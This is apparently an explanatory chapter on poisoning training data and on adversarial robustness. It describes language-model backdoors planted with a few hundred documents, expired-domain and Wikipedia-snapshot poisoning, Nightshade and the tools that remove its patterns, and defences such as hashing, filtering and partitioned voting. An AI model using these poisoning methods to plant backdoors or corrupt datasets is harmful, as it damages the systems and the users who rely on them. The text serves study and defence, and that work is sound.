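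By comparison, the gibberish backdoor required no optimisation. Its 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens, which a short program could generate in seconds.

### Buying expired web addresses

A poisoner still has to get the examples into somebody's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this for large image collections. Many of these collections are too big, or legally too risky, to distribute as files, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names later expire. Anyone who buys one can then serve different images from the old addresses, and the list will still pair them with the original captions.

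Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 408 million images) or COYO-700M (about 747 million) for no more than $60 a year by buying expired domains at July 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older collections have more expired domains, and the same $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces from 2014. New collections are also vulnerable because domains can expire while the collection is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

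The $60 buys control over images but does not guarantee a successful attack. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so they need images whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues selected suitable images from LAION-400M on domains that cost $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of the images in their own local copy. They then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. A second attack, also with 1,000 images, made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. Each attack used only 0.00025% of the collection, so a tiny share was again enough to change how a model classified a chosen picture.

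The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers also measured how often people download them. They bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. LAION-400M accounted for at least ten a month. They returned an error message for every request and altered nothing.

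The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already used this method. In CC-3M, a collection of 3.3 million images, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was only serving advertisements. They checked a sample of a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found none that were suspicious. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack through expired domains by 2022, but a careful attacker who altered a few hundred images could have escaped notice.

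Text can be even cheaper to poison. Developers often train language models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a predictable order at a steady speed, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit the page just before. The snapshot keeps the false version permanently, even though volunteers usually repair the live page within minutes. The attack costs no money, but the edits take time and Wikipedia may block the account.

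### Fingerprints and filters

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers of image collections publish a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes in any way. The user's software computes the hash of each downloaded image and discards the image if its hash doesn't match the published one. Computing hashes costs almost nothing. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted the recommendation, but three collections released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

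The check also discards harmless images, because a website that resizes or recompresses an image changes its hash. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M differed noticeably from the originals. Most of these changes were presumably innocent, but strict checking would have discarded at least 45% of the collection. The check also can't detect poison that was online before the maintainer's first visit, because a matching hash shows only that an image is the one the maintainer collected.

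The fixes for Wikipedia would also be inexpensive. Wikipedia could copy articles into the snapshot in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. The delay would make the snapshot slightly out of date, but that hardly matters for a model that will take months to train.

When text comes from the open web, there is often no trusted original to compare it with, and a developer has to filter by content. Because a backdoor needs a minimum number of documents, a filter doesn't have to be perfect. If it removes 60% of the poison, then 250 documents become 100, which was too few in the tests by Souly and colleagues. If it removes a share r, an attacker who needs m documents to survive has to submit

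$$\frac{m}{1-r}$$

A filter that catches 99% therefore raises the requirement from 250 documents to 25,000.

Developers can also tolerate many false alarms when filtering training data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens make up about 260 million documents, and a filter that wrongly removed 1% of them would discard 2.6 million. Losing them would hardly harm the model, whereas a spam filter that blocked 1% of legitimate email would infuriate its users.

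The difficulty is detecting the poisoned documents. Random tokens stand out, so a filter could easily find documents that contain them, but a harmful answer in fluent English looks much more like normal text. Souly and colleagues also mention a method that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without including that prompt in the training data, so a filter for suspicious prompts would find nothing.

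### Cleaning a poisoned model

A defender who suspects a backdoor in a finished model could search for the trigger, but testing every possibility is impractical. For a trigger of just three ordinary words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. Some methods narrow the search by looking for internal units that behave suspiciously, or by using gradients to find words that strongly change the output.

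Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even when the developer doesn't know the trigger. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after about 100,000 harmless examples. A developer could get some of this protection without additional training by using untrusted data first and carefully checked data last. In pretraining, the effect was slower and less reliable. Pythia's German backdoor faded gradually over at least 1,700 further updates, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

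Retraining the model from scratch on verified data is the most reliable remedy, but the developer must pay the full cost of training again and know which data to leave out.

### A vote among 250 models

None of these methods proves that a model is safe from a given amount of poison. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced, does give a proof for classifiers. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, describe how it works:

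1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a hash of the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show every new input to all k models and output the label with the most votes.

The hash ensures that adding an example changes only one part, so one poisoned example can change only one model and its vote. If the leading label has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, changing the result takes at least (v₁ − v₂)/2 poisoned examples.

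Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 170 vote for "ship", 50 for "truck" and the other 30 for various labels. "Ship" leads by 120 votes. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "ship" to "truck", which reduces the lead by two. Up to 59 poisoned examples therefore can't change the answer, even if the attacker designs them to defeat this defence. The same reasoning holds for any input, including one with a trigger.

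Splitting the training data to obtain this proof makes the classifier much less accurate. If 250 models share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each learns from only 200 images, or about 20 per class. Such models make many mistakes, and voting can correct only some of them. Using fewer models gives each one more data but lowers the number of poisoned examples the vote can withstand. Training all the models doesn't have to take more computing than training a single network of the same size, because the parts add up to the original dataset. But every classification requires running 250 models instead of one.

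The trade-off looks much worse for a language model. A developer would need more than 500 models to guarantee that 250 poisoned documents couldn't change an answer, even if all the models agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the single model that the group would replace.

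### The lethal dose

Wang and colleagues suggest that no defence can do much better. Their Lethal Dose Conjecture concerns a training set of N examples and a task for which even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to give an accurate answer. It states that any defence can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned examples:

$$\text{tolerable poison} \;\le\; c\,\frac{N}{n}$$

where c is a constant that the conjecture does not specify.

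With 50,000 training examples, the limit is around 250 poisoned ones if the task needs 200 examples, 10 if it needs 5,000, and two if it needs 25,000. A hospital with 2,000 labelled scans and a task that needs 500 could tolerate only about four poisoned scans, whatever defence it used. Since c is unknown, the true limits could be several times higher or lower.

The idea behind the conjecture is that a learner must see n clean examples together to understand the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random set of n contains one poisoned example on average, and only about 37% of such sets contain none. The defender then has trouble finding enough clean examples to learn from.

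Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks, but it remains unproven for real photographs or text. One of the tasks is memorising unrelated facts. Suppose there are 1,000 facts, and each training example states one of them at random. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples (n) before it is likely to have seen the fact it will be asked about. In a training set of a million examples (N), each fact appears about 1,000 times, which is N/n. An attacker who alters those 1,000 examples can leave the learner with no way to recover the fact.

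If it is true, voting among separately trained models is close to the best possible defence, apart from a constant factor. The defender can then improve it mainly by finding methods that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the voting models on automatically varied copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, each model needed only half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could train twice as many models. The vote then withstood about twice as much poison at similar accuracy. On German traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote withstood more than three times as much poison. This required longer training, with 600 passes through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 200.

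The conjecture implies that a larger training set can make a task safer. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of how much clean text there was, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and they trained their models with none. With n fixed, a defender who has 20 times as much data can train 20 times as many voting models and withstand about 20 times as much poison. An ordinary model gets no such benefit from extra data. Developers of language models can't easily use this defence because they generally want to train one model on all the data to make it as capable as possible, so n is close to N and the ratio is close to one.

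### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to help damage AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project supplies links that owners can hide in their pages, where the crawlers that collect training data will follow them. The links lead to what the project calls a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data, mainly code with logical errors and other bugs. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies. On its website, the group says it regards machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and wants to damage it. Some artists use altered images for the narrower purpose of keeping AI models from copying their work.

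Landymore reports no measurement of the project's effect, and says it is not yet known how many sites will take part or how easily companies can filter out the material. The project aims at general damage, so it probably needs a share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents. If it had to supply 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it would need 10 billion tokens, about 24,000 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. A program can generate that much text, but crawlers would have to collect it and filters would have to let it through. Correct code from the rest of the web would also contradict it, and Carlini and colleagues note that large networks are very resilient to random errors in their training data.

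A company that wants to exclude the material can visit the links and use what it finds to train a filter. The project can respond by changing its output, but it can't hide that output from the companies without also hiding it from their crawlers. Smaller developers may be more exposed, since they have fewer people to maintain filters and the same number of bad pages makes up a larger share of a small dataset. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage.

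AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. The group was founded in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In the clearest reported success of this movement, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This may not have involved training data, because search summaries usually draw on pages that the software fetches when someone asks a question. If the claim came from such a page, the search company could correct the error by excluding the page, without retraining the model.

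## Artists' poisoned images and the tools that clean them

Artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work can ask to be left out, but companies can ignore the request. Some artists instead alter their pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on the pictures learns something wrong. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago. VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available* repeats the developers' example of a picture that looks to people like a cow in a green field but that a model treats as a large leather purse in the grass. A model trained on enough of these pictures will draw purses when someone asks for cows.

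Artists' poisoned images target image generators rather than classifiers. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion uses an encoder to compress each training picture into a shorter list of numbers called features. The model learns to remove noise from these features, using the picture's caption as a guide. After training, it can turn pure noise into features that fit a written request, then decode them into a picture. Because the model learns from features instead of pixels, an artist can alter what it learns by changing a picture's features.

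### Dogs with the features of cats

The simplest way to poison such a model is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that 1,000 of these mismatched pairs reliably made a model draw cats when asked for dogs. However, software that compares pictures with their captions could catch 89% of the pairs, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

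Nightshade uses real dog photographs with honest captions and changes only their features:

1. Choose the concept to poison, such as "dog", and a destination concept, such as "cat".
2. Collect captioned dog photographs and keep those whose captions are closest in meaning to "dog", as measured by a model's text encoder. Pick some of these at random.
3. Ask an open image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. The results are called anchor images.
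4. Pair each photograph with an anchor, then adjust the photograph's pixels until its features resemble the anchor's.

Step 4 searches for the change δ that minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here x is the photograph, x_a the anchor and F the encoder. LPIPS estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person. The second term is zero while that difference stays within the limit p, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The search is much like an evasion attack on a classifier, except that it targets the encoder and the artist runs it before the model trains.

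### How many pictures it takes

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing ones (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 new images each. They attacked 121 concepts, made up of 91 objects and 30 art styles. The models generated the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned images, and more than 84% of the time with 200. When the researchers used one model to make the poisoned images and attacked another, 200 images still succeeded in 72% to 90% of cases.

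Such a small number of poisoned images can work because they compete only with clean pictures of the same or related things. LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set, has 600 million captioned images, but over 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with fewer than 240,000 images. Clean dog photographs also vary in breed, pose and background, so they push the model in different directions. The poisoned ones all push it towards the same typical cat, because an image generator made their anchor images from one short prompt.

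The number of poisoned images needed depends on the amount of clean data, unlike the 250 documents that could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. A common word like "dog" appears with many clean images, and each one counteracts the poison. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success was about 2% of the number of clean images of related concepts. That model's training data had an average of 2,260 related images per concept, so 2% is about 45. The average for the existing models was 986,000. If the 2% rule held at that scale, which nobody has tested, poisoning one concept in a model trained from scratch on 600 million images would take about 20,000 poisoned images.

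The existing models were easier to poison than this suggests because the researchers only updated them instead of training them from scratch. A random 100,000 images from a collection of that kind would contain about 160 related to an average concept, so 100 poisoned images would be a large share of the new training images for that concept. Companies often update models this way too, but poisoning a larger update would take more poisoned images.

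### Puppies, huskies and Michael Whelan

A company can't avoid the poison by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in its users' requests. Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, then measured how often the model drew the wrong thing when asked for other concepts. They grouped those concepts by distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's space, where similar meanings lie close together.

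| Distance from poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong with 100 poisoned images | Wrong with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned models were wrong in up to 8% of cases by the same measure, so the last row shows no effect. The effect of poisoning doesn't always follow this distance. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, even when the request didn't mention fantasy.

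Poisoning many concepts at once can damage the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL produced noticeably worse images even of concepts they had not targeted. The 25,000 poisoned images, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, made up 20% of the data used to update the model, so general damage still took a large share of the data, as in other indiscriminate attacks.

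The researchers also tried several ways of filtering out the poison. Discarding the images with the highest training loss removed 47% of the poisoned ones and 10% of the clean ones. With 300 poisoned images per concept, that left 159, which was still enough for the attack to work. Software that checks captions against pictures did no better, because it uses a different encoder and still identified the image as a dog, matching the caption. These were all general-purpose filters, and none had been trained on examples of Nightshade's changes.

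### Protecting one artist's style

Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, has a narrower purpose. Someone who wants to copy an artist can fine-tune a model at home on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) describes making small changes to the pictures that shift their style in the model's features, so that the fine-tuned model produces a recognisably different style. This works only if most of the copied pictures are protected, whereas Nightshade has to work when nearly all the training pictures are clean, and its effects reach every user of the model. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze's method for Nightshade's purpose, they needed 800 images.

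Choices that an artist can't control can weaken Glaze's protection. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, fine-tuned a model on protected pictures with a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used, and this alone weakened the protection considerably. They then tried "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and passes it through a public model for enlarging images. That model was trained to clean up noisy pictures, and it removed much of Glaze's pattern along with the noise.

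Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They asked paid online workers to compare imitations based on protected pictures with imitations based on unprotected ones, and concluded that people could easily bypass all three tools. Few of the artists they approached wanted to take part, so most of the judges were not artists. They argue that lay opinion still matters, because an artist's customers may be no more expert.

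Glaze's developers confirmed that the method substantially weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They then released version 2.1, which was meant to resist it. They also said that the cleaning replaces many of the picture's own pixels with guesses, so it removes some of the style the copier wants. Faces and heavily textured work suffer most, while pictures with smooth, flat colours are easier to clean. They later ran Hönig and colleagues' own code, which produced better-looking pictures than their first attempt to reproduce the method.

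The developers also argue that a tool can be worth releasing even if someone may eventually break it. "Security is an ongoing battle," they write, comparing Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, and they expect artists to apply new versions to their pictures as attacks appear. The comparison holds for new work, but a new version of Glaze can't change a picture that somebody has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures per artist, so a copier who saved that many under an old version doesn't need pictures protected by a newer one.

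### Learning the pattern from the tool itself

Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, whatever protection it carries. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to recognise the patterns that protection tools add. Anyone can run a clean picture through Nightshade and subtract the original from the result to get the pattern. With enough examples, a network can learn to estimate the pattern from the altered picture alone. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which used LightShed in its experiments, reports that LightShed reconstructs the pattern and detects protected pictures by entropy, a measure of how much information a signal contains. LightShed then subtracts the pattern from the picture.

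In the test, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. If artists need 100 poisoned images to survive filtering, then by the leaky-filter formula from the case of poisoned text, they would have to get about 190 into a collection protected by the best of Shan and colleagues' filters, or 500,000 into one protected by LightShed.

Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed works against Glaze and generalises across protection methods, so one model can recognise pictures altered by different tools. This helps a developer less if a new tool uses patterns designed to evade LightShed. The 99.98% figure is a detection rate and does not measure how closely a cleaned picture matches the original. But the match need not be perfect, as long as the encoder again gives the picture of the dog the features of a dog.

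The makers of protection tools could test new patterns against LightShed before releasing them, and LightShed's creators say they want to help artists build stronger tools. LightShed's website offers the code only to researchers who request it, but a company with its own engineers could build something similar, since the method relies on protection tools that anyone can download. Keeping a protection tool's code secret doesn't prevent this. For example, Glaze has no public code, but Hönig and colleagues tested it by running the released program.

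*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (February 2026) suggests that some people will be able to remove the protection with an ordinary image-to-image model instead of a special filter. It warns that these models will keep improving and may make the problem worse. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), which studies protection against unauthorised editing, points out that artists' tools compute the pattern against one particular model, while the person who downloads the picture may use another. That person can also train a cleaning model on ordinary public pictures without knowing which protection the artist used.

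### The artist has to go first

The artist, who makes the pattern, has to commit first, which reverses the order in adversarial training. Let H(δ, g) be the harm to a model when an artist publishes the pattern δ and the developer uses the method g to clean the pictures and train on them. Whatever H is,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{g}\, H(\delta, g) \;\le\; \min_{g}\,\max_{\delta}\, H(\delta, g)$$

On the left side of the inequality, the artist publishes the best available pattern first, and the developer chooses the best reply to it. On the right, the developer commits to a method first, and the artist responds. The harm on the left can't be greater than the harm on the right, so the artist never gains by going first. The inequality doesn't show how large the disadvantage is, but LightShed's detection rate suggests that it is large for Nightshade.

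Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) had already made this argument in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, about tools that alter personal photographs to confuse face recognition. Someone alters a photograph once, but it has to fool every future model, including those trained to resist the alteration. A company doesn't have to study the tool, because it can keep the pictures and wait for better models. A single later success by the company undoes the protection of every picture it has collected, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that the two sides are in an arms race.

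Nightshade can still help the artist for a while if a developer trains on the poisoned pictures before anyone has built a good filter. Shan and colleagues argue that such a developer has few options besides returning to an older version of the model. In their tests, a model poisoned with 500 images still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones. However, the developer can clean the stored pictures before training the next model, and the artist can't take them back.

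### Ninety-four seconds a picture

Nightshade took an average of 94 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX, a powerful desktop graphics card. An artist with 200 pictures would need a little over five hours, and would have to repeat the work for each new version of the tool. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a faster processor, each picture would cost about 8 cents.

The developer pays most of its costs once for each collection of pictures. Suppose it makes 10,000 examples with Nightshade, at 94 seconds each, and trains a filter on them that checks 100 pictures a second. At the same hourly price, making the examples would cost about $800 and checking 600 million pictures about $5,000. The developer would also pay to train the filter, but only once for each new kind of pattern. Shan and colleagues cite an estimate of $600,000 for training the first version of Stable Diffusion, so making the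 examples and checking the pictures would add about 1% to that cost.

Nightshade's developers never expected it to be unbeatable. They want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying for licences becomes a realistic alternative, according to their statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024). On the assumptions above, the filter costs about a thousandth of a cent per picture, which is far too little to make a licence look cheap by comparison.

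Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would be useful even if companies could detect it, because a company that discards every flagged picture stops training on the work of the artists who protected them. LightShed lets the company clean the pictures and keep them instead. A company with hundreds of millions of pictures loses little by discarding the flagged ones, but someone who wants to imitate a particular artist has no substitute for that artist's pictures and so has much more reason to clean them.

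## Whether more accurate systems are easier to manipulate

The claim that more accurate models are easier to fool can mean different things. One meaning is that, of two ordinary models, the more accurate one can be fooled by a smaller change to its input. Another is that hardening a model against attack makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. A third is that accurate models attract more attackers because more people rely on them. Any one of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

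### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, none of them hardened against attack. They took the same 1,000 photographs for every network, dropped those the network already misclassified, and searched for the smallest change to each remaining photograph that would make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label. The search succeeded almost every time on every network, so the networks differed only in how large the change had to be.

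More accurate networks generally needed less. For changes measured by the L-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the fitted line is

$$\text{change needed} = 0.029 \ln(\text{error rate}) + 0.062$$

AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning for images, gets 43.1% of unaltered photographs wrong, which corresponds on the line to a change of about 0.038, or 10 grey levels out of 256. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18, gets 17.3% wrong and needs a change of only about 3 grey levels. The trend also appeared with L2 changes and with an estimate that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

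Su and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the comparison on 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly. They did this to rule out the possibility that an accurate network looked fragile only because its test included more difficult photographs.

However, the line was fitted to only six of the 18 networks, chosen because no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness. The other 12 follow the trend less closely. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, is about as inaccurate as AlexNet but was among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly harder to fool under the L-infinity norm, and generally more accurate too. A network's design therefore mattered more than its size, and the newer designs happened to be both more accurate and easier to fool.

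The line also can't continue for long, because it reaches zero at an error rate of about 12%, which would mean that a network with that error rate gives the wrong label to an unchanged image. The difference between 3 and 10 grey levels matters little to someone who makes stickers or printed shirts, which change pixels by far more than 10 levels.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of strong and weak features to explain why accuracy and fragility might go together. Tramèr and Boneh later adapted the model to show that resistance to two kinds of noise can conflict. In the 2018 model, the strong feature matches the input's class, +1 or −1, 95% of the time.

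As before, suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the class. A classifier that uses only their average is about 99.9% accurate, but an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 reverses the average and cuts the accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because the shift is too small to reverse that feature.

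Can some cleverer combination of the features score well on both? Consider an input of class +1 whose strong feature happens to be −1. To get it right, a classifier must trust the weak features over the strong one. An attacked input of class −1 usually looks exactly like this, with a strong feature of −1 and weak features that point to +1, so the same classifier gets that one wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. If δ is the error rate on unaltered inputs, it follows that

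$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Extra training data can't raise these limits, because they follow from how the inputs are distributed. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough examples made a classifier robust.

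The defence lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points but raises accuracy under attack by almost 95 points. By the break-even formula, it is worth using if the defender expects more than about 5% of inputs to be attacked.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its own definition. The objection has some force because, in the model, an input whose weak features average −0.03 almost certainly belongs to class −1, whichever way its strong feature points. A classifier that outputs −1 is giving the most probable answer, and we count it as fooled only because we know what the input was before the shift. Photographs work like this only if they contain weak features that networks use and people ignore.

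### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real images. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry the image is. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the class y, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

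$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The weak features in the example above meet only the first condition. To find out whether photographs contain features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
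2. Add a small adversarial pattern that makes an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Store the picture with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

Every label in this set looks wrong to a person. If adversarial patterns were meaningless quirks of one network, the new network would learn nothing useful from them.

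| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because every image in that training set that looks like a dog to a person is labelled "cat". A network that had learned the visible shapes would therefore do worse than guessing on the real test. With random labels, a little of the visible content may leak through and help, as a reply to the study showed.

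In the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep only what a hardened network responds to. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks considerably better than usual.

Networks therefore use fragile features because these help to classify unaltered pictures. This also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same features. In a test of five network designs, adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

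A network can become more accurate by using robust features better, so the finding doesn't establish that every gain in accuracy makes a network more fragile. Not every adversarial example exploits a useful feature, either. Ilyas and colleagues cite a researcher who constructed some from which a new network learned nothing. They also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one because nothing in the training favours the robust one.

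### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier for real photographs can be robust without losing any accuracy. They measured the L-infinity distance between every training picture and the nearest one with a different label.

| Images | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ budget |
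|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy pictures. A ratio above 2 means that no two pictures from different classes can be made identical by altering both within the budget. The model of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this property because its noisy features let the two classes overlap.

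Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier then exists. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and outputs the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, an unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 54 grey levels from every other class. If an attacker changes each pixel by 8 levels, the image is still within 8 levels of the cat class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier still outputs "cat".

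However, this classifier needs every picture that could belong to each class. With 50,000 examples, a new photograph of a cat is not at distance 0 from the stored cats and may well be closer to a stored dog. The proof shows that the pictures in these sets don't force a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show how to train a network that avoids one.

Distances between pictures in a data set can also make the classes seem more distinct than people find them. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some CIFAR-10 pictures after changes of at most 8 grey levels, though the nearest picture of another class in the set is 54 levels away. The altered pictures fall in the gap between classes, where the data set has no examples.

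In practice, the downside of hardening varied a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained networks both normally and adversarially, then attacked them with ten gradient steps at the budgets in the table above.

| Images | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Hardened: clean | Hardened: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (smaller network) | 99.20% | 59.83% | 99.31% | 97.21% |
| SVHN house numbers | 95.85% | 2.66% | 91.68% | 54.17% |
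| CIFAR-10 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.47% | 7.89% | 90.33% | 82.25% |

Hardening lowered accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on the digits. It lowered accuracy by three points on Restricted ImageNet, but that test used a simplified set of classes and the model gained resistance only to changes of about one grey level, so the result is a poor guide to full ImageNet.

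Much of the loss came from poor generalisation. The hardened CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.84% of its unaltered training pictures but only 83.51% of new ones. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy on house numbers from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. That both rose together suggests they were not already in unavoidable conflict.

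*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. On RobustBench, larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images have reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, relative to the same ordinary network, from about eight percentage points to about one.

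However, the effect of more data is less clear than this suggests. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most visibly on digits. With more pictures for both, the ordinary networks improved faster and overtook the adversarially trained ones. The gap on RobustBench may therefore have narrowed partly because the record holder trained on synthetic pictures that the ordinary network lacked.

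Current methods of hardening classifiers usually lower their accuracy on photographs, though the loss has shrunk. Nobody has shown that the loss must persist, but the separation between classes is only weak evidence that it will disappear.

### When the right answer changes

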